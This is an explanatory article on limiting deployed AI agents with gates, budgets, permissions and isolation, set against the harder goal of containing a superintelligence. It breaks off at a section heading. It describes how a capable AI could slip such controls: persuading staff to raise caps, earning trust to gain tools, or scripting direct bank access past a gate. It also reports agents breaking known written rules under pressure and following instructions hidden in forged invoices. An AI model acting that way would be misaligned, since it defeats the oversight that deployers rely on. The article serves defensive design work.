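# Limiting AI systems at deployment and constraining a superintelligence: what runtime limits can and cannot do

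## What is the difference between limiting a deployed system and constraining a superintelligence?

A runtime limit is a restriction, enforced from outside the AI model, on what an AI system can do while it runs. Examples include a spending cap on an AI purchasing assistant, a list of the only files the assistant may open, and a switch that cuts off its access to the bank. Companies limit such a system for the same reason they limit what a new employee can sign for, which is to make some mistakes rarer or less harmful. AI safety researchers also discuss using the same devices to contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical system vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks. This use is far more ambitious, and it is easy to mistake evidence that limits reduce mistakes or harm in deployed systems for evidence that they could contain a superintelligence.

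### Models, agents and deployment

Training produces a model, which is a program that takes an input, such as text, and computes an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, distinguishes the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface, content filters or web access. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

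A model alone only returns outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its outputs become actions. For example, an office assistant might have two tools, one that sends email and one that moves money out of the company's account. When an employee forwards it an invoice, the program around the model gives the model the invoice and a description of the two tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool, the payee and the amount. The program reads the call, instructs the bank, and feeds the bank's reply back to the model. The model then produces either another call or a closing message.

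The model can affect the company's money in the bank only through ordinary software, and that software can reject a call. A gate is a check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action. Alongside the gate, a budget caps a quantity that accumulates, such as money or computing time. Isolation confines the system to listed files, networks and machines, and a stop mechanism ends the system's activity without needing its cooperation.

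Runtime limits apply late in the process, when a trained model is deployed. As Bengio and colleagues describe training, developers first feed the model immense amounts of data in pre-training. In post-training they refine it, often with rewards for desirable outputs, and alternate this with tests until the results meet their specification. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Deployment is the use of the trained model for real work, including work inside the developer's own company, so a model that writes code for its maker is already deployed even if no customer ever uses it. A runtime limit doesn't change the weights, so an assistant with a £500 payment cap is the same model, with the same tendencies, as one without a cap.

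### Motives, capabilities and environment

Whether an agent does harm depends on its disposition, its abilities, and what its surroundings let it do. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith treats disposition as a matter of motives and groups the other two factors as options, which depend on the AI's capabilities and environment. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same factors to describe how people might lose control of AI systems. Their scenarios require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity.

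The company with the office assistant could look for a model whose training has made it reliably honest about invoices, choose one too weak to write a persuasive letter, or leave the model unchanged and configure the payment software.

Runtime limits are part of an AI's environment. Carlsmith counts restrictions on tools, resources and communication channels among the ways to harden an AI's "local environment", roughly the setting where its developers intend it to operate, as opposed to the defences of the wider world. Bengio and colleagues divide the deployment environment into criticality (how important the systems the AI touches are), access (the channels through which it can affect anything) and permissions (what it has authority to do). The assistant's bank account falls under criticality, its email connection under access, and its authority to start a payment under permissions.

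Some limits on a system's environment also reduce its capability. For example, current models solve harder problems when they have more computing power at the time of use, so a limit on that computation makes them less capable.

Deployers have a practical reason to start by limiting an AI system's environment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would let an AI cause a loss of control, or on the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. That agreement may take a long time, but deployers don't need it to restrict a system's tools and permissions to what the task strictly requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. This is a good argument about what people can usefully do now. Later systems may be harder to limit this way, because the people who can grant permissions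 are part of the environment, and the playbook warns that a highly advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more.

The environment also affects how far a failure escalates. A failure escalates when the harm or the system's access grows beyond the first step. If the assistant pays a £400 invoice that the company does not owe, it has failed. If it pays the invoice again every hour, the harm escalates. If it gets the password to a second account by email, its access escalates, even though no more money has moved yet.

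Stix and colleagues grade such events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The repeated invoice would be a "deviation", their mildest grade, which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may take great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their main example is human extinction. They also observe that a malfunction is more likely to cascade when the surrounding systems are complex and there is little time to respond.

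### Bostrom's classification

The idea of controlling a powerful AI by restricting its surroundings is older than today's agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the standard vocabulary for it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The "control problem" is how to get an advanced AI to do what its makers want, and Bostrom divided the possible answers into motivation selection and capability control. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes capability control as limiting the system so that it cannot pose a threat, whatever its motivations.

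Danaher, who wrote that account, set out the methods in a longer summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Boxing restricts the physical and informational contact between the AI and the world. In its extreme form, the AI receives typed questions and may answer only yes or no. Stunting limits the AI's abilities by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires are detectors that shut the project down if the AI tries to breach its containment, shows an unexpected ability, or undergoes suspicious changes in its internal processing. Bostrom's list also includes incentive methods, which arrange the AI's situation so that cooperating is in its interest.

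He had doubts about all of them. A box has human gatekeepers, and a clever system could persuade them to let it out. Too much stunting leaves an ordinary dumb program, while too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicaps. An advanced AI might get past a tripwire in a way nobody anticipated, and developers tired of repeated shutdowns might weaken the tripwires.

Bostrom classified these control methods, but he did not invent boxing. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* also refers readers to work by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions, and by Roman Yampolskiy on "leakproofing". Bostrom's term "capability control" is much broader than Carlsmith's. Boxing isolates a system, and a tripwire is a detector attached to a stop mechanism, so both act on the environment in Carlsmith's sense. Of the restrictive methods, only stunting acts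 mainly on capability as Carlsmith defines it. Carlsmith notes that stunting is largely ruled out by definition for a full superintelligence, because a system held below superhuman level at some cognitive task is no longer vastly better than humans at all of them. Constraining a true superintelligence therefore depends mostly on its motives and environment.

### Two claims about limits

Two claims can now be stated exactly.

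Claim A: for a given system and a given set of tasks, runtime limits lower the frequency or the size of some failures.

Claim B: runtime limits hold against every strategy that a superintelligence could find.

Claim A is a comparison, so we can test it by running the same system on the same tasks with and without the limits and counting the errors that get through. Suppose the office assistant may pay only approved suppliers, at most £500 at a time and £2,000 a day. In a month of 1,000 invoices, it gets ten wrong. It misreads a decimal point in four and tries to pay out thousands, follows an instruction hidden in a forged invoice in three and tries to pay a stranger, and pays a small bill that the company has already settled in the other three. The limits stop the first seven payments. The three double payments go through because they are small and go to approved suppliers, but even a long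 run of them cannot cost more than £2,000 in a day. These figures are invented, but real evidence for claim A has this form. It covers only the kinds of error that the limits address, so it has no bearing on a tactless email to a client, which the payment rules do not cover.

Claim B has a different logical form because it covers every strategy open to a superintelligence with the same two tools. The claim is that the limits prevent each of these strategies from breaking the rule and from causing, by another route, the harm the rule was meant to prevent. One successful strategy is enough to make the claim false. The superintelligence's motives do not affect whether the claim is true. A superintelligence that wished the company well might never look for a gap, but its good behaviour would then come from its motives, and the limits would remain untested.

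The claims are related in one direction. A superintelligence could carry out any sequence of emails and payments that a weaker system could, including its mistakes. Limits that held against everything in S would therefore also stop every breach by the present-day assistant. If that assistant would otherwise commit some breaches, claim A follows.

The implication does not hold in reverse, so two common inferences fail. The pessimistic one is that the limits are useless because a superintelligence would get round them. But claim A depends only on the count of blocked payments, and discovering a strategy that defeats claim B would not release any of the seven. Such a strategy may also be far beyond the present assistant's abilities.

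Years of successful operation do not show that the limits will keep working as systems improve. One reason is that no finite record of runs covers every strategy in S. The more important reason is that most of the assistant's failures are mistakes, such as misplaced decimal points, which are not aimed at the limit and do not adapt when the software blocks them. A system looking for a way past the limits would concentrate on the cases the rules fail to cover, and a record of honest mistakes is least likely to contain those cases. Hostile testing helps, but only with strategies the testers can think of. More months of data would improve the estimate of how well the limits work for this assistant on these invoices, but would not provide an estimate for a different system or task.

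### The same two tools in other hands

If a superintelligence replaced the model in the office assistant and nothing else changed, the payment software would still refuse payments of £501 and payments to strangers. This example also assumes that the superintelligence wants the company's money for some purpose of its own.

It could use email to get around its limits without attacking the payment software, because the people who read its email have powers that it lacks. It could send the finance director an excellent case for raising the cap, or persuade a bookkeeper at an approved supplier to pass money on. It could also do flawless work for a year, until the company gives it a third tool out of gratitude. Each plan uses only permitted messages and permitted payments, so a gate that checks actions one at a time would not block any of them. Both systems were accurately described as having two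 tools, but that description greatly understates what the second could do with them.

A careful company could guard against each of these plans, for instance by requiring two signatures for any change to the cap. But a person thought of these plans, and the main argument against claim B is that a superintelligence could find strategies that people can neither foresee nor recognise. The company could also remove the email tool, which would rule out many strategies at once, but it is unclear how useful such a confined system would be.

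Limits may still have some effect on a superintelligence. Carlsmith is very sceptical of safety plans that depend on robustly closing off such a system's options without help from trusted, better-than-human AIs, and he thinks limiting options is most promising for systems that fall short of superintelligence. But he also holds that partial success can matter, because making it harder to go rogue, and less likely to work, can change what a superintelligence has reason to attempt. This is claim A applied to a superintelligence. It may well be true, but nobody can do the count because there is no such system to run with and without the limits.

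## How does a runtime limit work?

A payment by the office assistant shows how a runtime limit works. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses nearly the same assistant as a running example and gives it three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, it must keep its payments to each payee under a daily cap, and it must send nothing after the user revokes its access. Suppose the cap is £2,000 per payee per day, and the company still allows payments only to approved suppliers.

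### From the proposal to the bank

A printing firm sends an invoice for £400. The model reads it and outputs a tool call to pay it. The model does not have the bank password, so the call alone does not move any money. The program around the model passes the call to the gate.

The gate first puts the call in a standard form. Invoices might name the printer in full, by an abbreviation or only by an account number, and a cap per payee doesn't work if the software counts these as three payees. The gate therefore looks up the printer in the company's supplier directory. It also adds the date, which in Ray's design comes from a trusted clock. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a language for writing such rules, likewise takes an email recipient's address from a designated directory, so that an instruction hidden in a document cannot substitute another. *From Intent to Execution Grant*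 (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every detail of an action to have one fixed value before the check. If the payee or the amount changes later, the result counts as a new action and needs a new decision.

Next come the permissions and the budget. The printer is on the approved list and the assistant's access is still valid, so the payment is of a permitted kind. For the budget, the gate keeps a running total for each payee and day, and allows a payment of *v* only if

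spent + *v* ≤ cap.

If the printer has already received £1,500 today, the new total would be £1,900 and the payment may go ahead. A second £400 invoice on the same day would bring the total to £2,300, so the gate would block that payment.

The gate adds the £400 to the total before it contacts the bank. Otherwise, two payments could be checked against the old total of £1,500 and both pass. Shivakumar and colleagues deduct each call from the quota before making it, and a failed attempt still counts because the software may not know whether the action took effect. Wu and colleagues turn an approval into a grant that works once, for one exact action, and check it again when it is used. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. The second check also matters for Ray's third rule, since the user may revoke access between the approval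 and the payment.

Checking beforehand is especially important for payments and emails, because they affect outside parties and become irreversible as soon as the system sends them. *Kairos* (2026), a design for securing agents, keeps changes to the user's own data in a staging area until the monitor releases them. For payments and emails, the monitor has to hold the payment or message itself.

If the gate refuses a call, the model receives an error message instead of the bank's reply. Most models then drop the call. In the experiments of *AgentLTL* (2026), each block came with a warning, and models repeated the same call on their next turn after at most 4.08% of warnings for any layer of rules. That figure does not count attempts to reach the same end by a different route.

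Finally, the gate writes the call and the decision to a log. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) keeps a hash-chained log, where each entry contains a short digest of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The log does not block anything, but the company can use it to find errors the gate let through.

### What must be true for the gate to bind

Security engineers call a gate like this a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* gives the classical requirements: every action passes through the monitor, the agent cannot tamper with it, and people can analyse and test the monitor's behaviour. The monitor also needs trustworthy inputs.

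Wu and colleagues state that their specification cannot ensure that every action passes the gate. It defines a valid grant for a payment, but only the company can make sure that there is no other way to pay. If the assistant can also run programs and open a file that contains the bank password, it could write a short script that contacts the bank directly and transfers money without going through the gate.

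This problem is common with agents that work through a command line. *Tether* (2026) explains that existing monitors are designed for structured calls with explicit targets, while terminal commands are ambiguous. For instance, a command to run a script does not show which files the script will change. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts system calls, the requests that a program must make to the core of the operating system (the kernel) before it can open a file or a network connection. It checks these requests before the kernel acts on them, so a denied operation never takes effect, even if it was buried inside a script.

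The rule against tampering has to cover the gate's settings as well as its code. In Agenra, the agent may propose calls, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals. Shivakumar and colleagues proved many properties of their checking code, but they enforce this restriction on the agent inside a single Python process and say it would not hold against arbitrary Python code. The guarantee would not cover an agent that could run its own code in that process.

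Even a complete, untouched gate can fail if someone corrupts the data it reads. If a thief changes the printer's account number in the supplier directory, the gate will allow payments to the thief while following its rule exactly. A daily cap can similarly fail if someone changes the clock. Ray's rule on personal data is harder to enforce because no directory records whether an email contains personal data. A fallible judge has to decide, so the gate can guarantee less.

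### Permissions

A permission determines whether the assistant may take a given kind of action. Under the principle of least privilege, the assistant might be able to pay suppliers on an approved list but not add new ones. This prevents it from paying anyone not on the list, but it could still pay an approved supplier twice.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a feature of its software-development platform, describes such a list. The list groups tools by whether they read, write or delete. Administrators can let a tool run without approval, require a person to approve each use, or deny the tool, which hides it from the agent.

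Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, warns that developers who must approve many actions start to approve them without reading. It also advises against saving an approval for reuse, since permission given once to change a file for a good reason would let an attacker change it later.

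Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need the same treatment. NVIDIA recommends starting an agent with few or none and supplying only what the current task requires, ideally through a separate service that issues short-lived tokens. If the office assistant leaked a token that expired after ten minutes, nobody could use it after that, whereas a leaked permanent password would keep working until somebody noticed.

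Permissions that run out are easy to get wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, with the permissions listed in that order. An administrator widens the first entry to cover either file. The software uses the first entry that matches, so deleting A now uses up that entry. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the original permissions did not allow. The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test their method for catching such errors. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

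### Budgets

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent's operating environment, keeps budgets strictly separate from permissions, so an agent with budget left still needs permission to act. Budgets are most useful against repetition. If the assistant paid the £400 invoice every hour, the cap would block the sixth payment of the day.

Software that enforces a spending limit has to add up the payments. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to move $2,000 despite a lower limit. When the environment allowed violations, the agent made two transfers of $1,000. When the environment enforced the limit, the agent tried to move the whole sum at once and the software blocked it. A check on the size of each transfer would have passed both $1,000 transfers, but a running total would have caught the second one.

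A cap's effect also depends on which total it limits. Ray's cap applies to each payee separately, so an assistant with 30 approved suppliers could still spend £60,000 in a day. It could also pay the same supplier £2,000 just before midnight and £2,000 more just after. A company that wants to prevent either case needs an additional cap.

Budgets on computation guard against runaway spending. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from public reports about 21 software frameworks. In a typical case, an agent repeats a failing call that costs a few cents until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Khan looked for overruns, so the collection shows that they recur but not how often.

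### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, turn budgets of this kind into a formal scheme. They begin with a case from late 2025, in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their remedy is a contract, a specification that software enforces around the agent:

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

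*I* describes the inputs the agent receives, and *O* describes the output it must deliver and the minimum quality of that output. *S* lists the skills the agent may use, so an agent with a contract for data analysis cannot call a payment tool even if one is connected. *R* caps consumption of each resource *i* at a budget *b*ᵢ, such as 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). *T* gives a start time and a maximum duration. Φ is a weighted list of success conditions, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the total weight of the conditions met reaches a threshold. Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the work is done, including running out of any one resource.

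An agent may delegate part of its work to other agents, each with its own contract. The budgets it gives them must not add up to more than its own budget, a condition Ye and Tan call a conservation law.

Ye and Tan enforce contracts in two ways. Soft enforcement puts the agent's remaining budget in its prompt and relies on the agent to economise. Models often overrun a tight budget when they know it only from the prompt, so Ye and Tan add hard enforcement. An external monitor counts consumption after each action and halts the agent when consumption reaches a limit, whatever the agent does.

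The main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. Ye and Tan ran each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while the runs without it had no token limit and up to six rounds. Only the agents under contract received updates on their budget.

| | Without contract | With contract |
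|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance in tokens | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token cap cannot have caused the 90% saving. A single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have pushed the variance among the 70 contract runs above 30 million, three times the reported figure, so no run came near the cap. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds, the budget updates or both, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The agents under contract also solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

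In another experiment, a chain of three agents worked on 50 research topics with a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan found no violations of the conservation law, but this result concerns the budgets that the software assigned, which it could check by addition. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Quality scores varied far less under contract, with a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07 without one. Most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run reduces the ratio of the two variances from 26.7 to 1.4.

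The remaining experiments measured how tighter limits affect agents' work. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and medium reasoning solved 86%. The faster agents ran out of time on 26% of puzzles, so the time limit itself may account for most of their failures. On 24 tasks that required urgent crisis messages, agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

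### How one call overshoots a budget

The agent that used 56,000 tokens got past a hard limit of 40,000 because the provider reports a call's total tokens only after the model has finished its answer. By then the tokens have been used, and the monitor can only refuse the next call. A limit on bank transfers doesn't have this problem, because the amount of a transfer is known before it is made.

Ye and Tan do not break the 56,000 down by call, so suppose that the agent's first three calls used 12,000, 14,000 and 12,000 tokens. The total of 38,000 is below 40,000, so the monitor permits a fourth call. That call uses 18,000 tokens, which brings the total to 56,000, and the monitor halts the agent 40% over budget.

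Suppose a monitor permits a call whenever the total used so far is below the budget *B*, and one call can use at most *m*. This guarantees only that the final total stays below *B* + *m*. Ye and Tan therefore claim protection against many calls, such as an eleven-day loop, but not against a single call that uses a large amount.

The monitor can avoid the overshoot by reserving *m* tokens before each call. It permits a call only if the total so far plus *m* is at most *B*, and afterwards it replaces the reservation with the number of tokens the call used. If *m* is 20,000, the agent in the example can make its first two calls, which bring the total to 26,000. Adding another 20,000 would give 46,000, which is over budget, so the monitor refuses the third call. The agent stays within budget, but 14,000 tokens go unused even though the third call would have fitted.

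Khan tested this method on real model services. With a cap chosen to show the difference, none of the 30 sessions with reservations exceeded the cap, while all 30 without them did. The reservations were large, typically four to six times the actual cost with the default estimate. Counting the tokens exactly beforehand eliminated almost all of the excess but added one to two seconds to each call. The method also needs a reliable value of *m*. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because their providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual output cap does not limit.

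Running several agents at once makes the problem worse. If three agents each see that 10,000 tokens remain and each then uses 8,000, together they use 24,000. In Khan's test of this mistake, the agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but never with a counter that made each agent wait its turn.

### Isolation

Isolation also restricts actions that a rule about payments doesn't mention. NVIDIA treats three such restrictions as mandatory for agents that write and run code. Blocking network connections to unapproved sites keeps an agent from sending out stolen files or giving an attacker control of the machine. Blocking changes to files outside the working folder protects files such as those the computer runs automatically when a user opens a terminal. The third restriction blocks changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are, because these can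 start programs outside the sandbox or contain the agent's lists of allowed commands.

NVIDIA says the operating system should enforce these restrictions, because an application that checks tool calls cannot track an action once a tool starts another program. The operating system's restrictions apply to that program too. However, they depend on the kernel, which many sandboxes share with the rest of the machine, and a flaw in it can let code inside the sandbox take over the whole computer. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine, which runs a separate kernel, though it is somewhat slower.

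An isolated system can still misuse any connection its work requires. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* offers agents an optional list of sites programmers commonly need, and warns that an agent could use them to send data out. The office assistant has to reach its email server, so isolation would not stop it from emailing a customer's personal data to the wrong person.

### Rules in the prompt

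Writing the rules into the assistant's instructions would be much simpler, but the model could still break them. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break rules of this kind, using 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a finance document requires two signatures before a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. Nobody is available to sign, but the tool would accept the payment anyway.

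Across 12 openly available models, agents broke the rule in an average of 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in a company document. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to keep going until the task was complete and sent them back to work if they stopped early. Models differed widely. Under this pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

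Ignorance of the rule explains few of these violations. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of 98 such violations, Lee and colleagues found that in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

A payment tool that counted signatures itself would have blocked these payments from either model. *SOCpilot* (2026) reports the same effect for AI systems that help security teams respond to attacks. Models from different providers broke the same written policy at different rates, and a deterministic check brought all the rates close to zero. The check worked because every violation involved a missing approval, which software can detect.

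Some controls that look external are closer to rules in the prompt. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* distinguishes a container's boundary, which the agent cannot override, from "behavioral controls" that the agent's own software enforces. Some behavioral controls cover the agent's built-in tools but not arbitrary commands. Withholding a connection is simpler than either. If the assistant's machine has no route to the bank and nobody will make a payment for it, the assistant cannot pay anyone, however it interprets its instructions.

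### Failing open and failing closed

The limit itself can also break. When a gate stops working, it fails open if actions still go ahead and fails closed if they do not. Suppose the office assistant's gate cannot reach the database with the day's totals. The assistant then pays the printer without a cap if the gate fails open, and the payment is delayed if it fails closed.

GitLab describes a sandbox that restricts its agents' access to files and the network when they run as automated jobs on a server. By default the sandbox fails open, meaning that if it is missing or cannot start, the job runs without it and writes a warning to its log. The network rules then do not apply, so the agent can reach anything the server can reach. GitLab explains that this keeps jobs running, which is a reasonable aim for harmless jobs. But if the sandbox fails to start on one job in a hundred, that job has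 no isolation, and an attacker who can cause the failure can choose which job runs unprotected.

Administrators can change the setting so that a job fails if the sandbox is unavailable. Even then, the server checks only that a command with the right name exists. A project that supplies its own software image controls what that command does, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such a project.

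GitLab chose the opposite default for its tool permissions, so the agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error. But another version of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* states that the company does not enforce these permissions for jobs on its automation servers, which are the jobs whose sandbox fails open.

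## Which rules can a gate enforce, and at what cost?

A gate has to allow or block each action when the agent proposes it, using only a record of what has already happened. That record is enough to enforce the office assistant's payment cap, because the running total shows whether the next payment would exceed it. But it is not enough to enforce a rule that the assistant must eventually confirm every payment to the bookkeeper, because the record at the time of payment can't show whether the confirmation will follow.

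### Safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and whose only response is to halt the program when its next step would break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can repair it. The payment cap is a safety property because a run breaks it at the first payment that takes the total over £2,000, and no later payment can undo that.

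The proof relies on the fact that the monitor has no information about later steps. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt the program even if later steps would have made the run acceptable, because the program might stop before it reaches them. When the monitor rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps, so every rejected run must have a definite step at which it became unacceptable.

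Some useful rules don't have this form. In Schneider's example, a seller must provide a service after a customer pays for it. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else after the payment, but the program can still do nothing. Because the program might always deliver the service later, there is no step at which the monitor can tell that it has broken the rule.

A gate can't enforce rules about what a program reveals, for another reason. Suppose the company does not want the assistant's emails to reveal anything about staff salaries. Whether an email reveals a salary depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the salary had been different, and the record of a single run doesn't contain that. A monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send no email after opening the salary file", but this would also block harmless emails. Schneider points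 out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, but that the strictest possible rule forbids everything.

A gate also cannot enforce some safety properties. A rule that the assistant must answer urgent emails within an hour has a definite moment of violation, but halting the assistant does not prevent the violation, because the hour still runs out. Schneider shows that a gate can enforce the same kind of rule if the deadline is measured in program steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps.

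### Holding actions back

Some monitors can do more than halt a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) described monitors, called edit automata, that can also suppress a program's action or insert one of their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti et al., 2005) proved that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

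Under one definition, a monitor enforces a rule if it is both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Transparency is needed because a monitor that blocks everything is usually sound but useless.

An edit automaton gains its extra power by reporting that an action has succeeded while holding it back. When the program attempts a payment, for example, the monitor reports success but withholds the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both together. If the program never issues the confirmation, the monitor never releases the payment, so the rule still holds. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all.

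This works when a compliant run keeps returning to a point where everything so far obeys the rule, because the monitor can then release the actions it has held. If the assistant confirms each payment before making the next, the run reaches such a point after every confirmation. But if each confirmation covers only one payment and the assistant always makes the next payment before confirming the last, there is always a payment awaiting confirmation, even though each one is eventually confirmed. The monitor can never safely release what it holds, so it cannot be transparent here. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for a rule that a program must eventually close every file or other resource it opens. They found that edit automata can enforce the rule for one resource but not for two or more.

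The method also requires that nothing outside the monitor has to carry out the action before the monitor decides whether to allow it. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to really send it. The office assistant has the same problem if the payment confirmation must include a reference number that the bank issues only after it has moved the money. A monitor that waits for that confirmation before it releases the payment will wait forever.

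### Rules for irreversible actions

Ray studied what a gate can enforce if it cannot hold actions back or undo the ones it allows. His work is a single-author preprint from July 2026, which he describes as the extended version of a paper still under review, so his theorems are less settled than the older ones they build on.

Ray requires such a gate to be sound against every possible sequence of proposals. His version of transparency is stricter than the one for edit automata, because a compliant run must pass through unchanged at every step, without even a delay. He also assumes that at least one run complies with the rule. Under these conditions, he proves that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if two things are true:

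1. The rule is a safety property.
2. The gate can recognise the permitted histories, meaning the sequences of actions that have not yet broken the rule.

What a gate can recognise depends on its memory and the facts it receives. The gates in Ray's main theorem have a fixed set of internal states, a few stored values, and counters, including a separate one for each payee if the rule needs it. They can also receive answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and the theorem assumes these answers are always correct.

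The payment cap meets both conditions, because the gate's running totals show whether a history is permitted. The rule against sending anything after the user revokes access is even simpler, because the gate only has to store whether the user has done so.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the first condition, and no gate can enforce it. In one run, the assistant pays a bill and then confirms the payment. This run complies, so the gate must allow the payment. In another run, the assistant pays the same bill and then does nothing. Both runs begin with the same proposal, so the gate must allow the payment here too, and the confirmation never comes. Blocking the payment would prevent this, but it would also block the run that complies. Ray shows that deciding at random does not help, and neither does replacing the payment with a different action.

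In practice, a company can often avoid this limit by changing the rule to one that a gate can enforce. It could require the bookkeeper's approval before each payment, which is a safety property. It could also forbid any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which would leave at most one payment without a confirmation. However, this would block an assistant from making two payments and then confirming both, which the original rule permits. A deadline for the confirmation would not help much, since the gate cannot keep the deadline from passing before the payment is confirmed.

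Rules that require one step before another can also cover complicated work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VIGIL*, a gate that checks each proposed tool call against the whole history of the run. In one of their examples, an agent processing video for a self-driving car must estimate how the camera moved, validate the estimate, and only then use it to find moving objects. In a recorded run, the agent skipped the validation. Every call looked normal on its own, and the final output passed its format check. The violation appeared only in the history, which contained no validation between the estimate and its use. VIGIL is designed to block the object-finding step in such a case before it takes effect.

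VIGIL also accepts rules that require a step to happen later in the run, but it can check them only when the run ends, which is too late to prevent a violation.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its final check is exact logic, so the errors probably arise earlier, when software translates a written rule into a formula or a raw command into an event. Schneider had warned of this problem. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message.

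### Checking whether a rule can ever be broken

A company with many rules would also want to check them before relying on them, because a mistake can leave a rule that never blocks anything. For example, if a spending limit applied only to payments marked as both domestic and foreign, it would never block a payment, and the company would wrongly believe its spending was limited.

Ray proves that no program can find all such mistakes if the rule language has two counters that a rule can raise, lower and test for zero. With a suitable encoding, a machine with two such counters and a list of simple instructions can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Computer scientists have long known that no general method can determine whether such a machine will ever halt.

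Ray converts any machine of this kind into a rule. Each time the agent takes a certain action, the rule's counters change as they would under the machine's next instruction. The agent breaks the rule if the machine reaches its halt instruction. A program that could always determine whether the agent can break a given rule would therefore also determine whether any given machine halts, which is impossible. This makes the question "undecidable", meaning that no checker can answer it correctly for every rule, though one may still do so for many.

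The gate can easily enforce these rules by updating two counters after each action and blocking any action that would complete a violation. But it is hard to predict, before any actions occur, whether a violation is possible.

The question is decidable for caps and revocations. A spending total only goes up, and the rule compares it with a fixed number. If the cap is £2,000 and all payments are in whole pounds, a checker can treat every total above £2,000 as the same, which leaves 2,002 cases. Payees do not affect each other's totals, so the checker needs to examine only one, however many the company has. A revocation adds only a yes-or-no value. These simplifications reduce an infinite number of possible histories to a finite search. Ray shows that the search is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The search may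 still take a very long time for complicated rules.

Some ordinary rules fall outside this class. "Never pay out more than the company has received" compares two running totals with each other rather than with a fixed number. A gate could enforce this rule with one subtraction, but Ray's method for checking rules does not cover it. He notes that allowing comparisons between counters can make a language as powerful as one whose counters can go down, even if its own counters only go up.

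### Rules that need a judge

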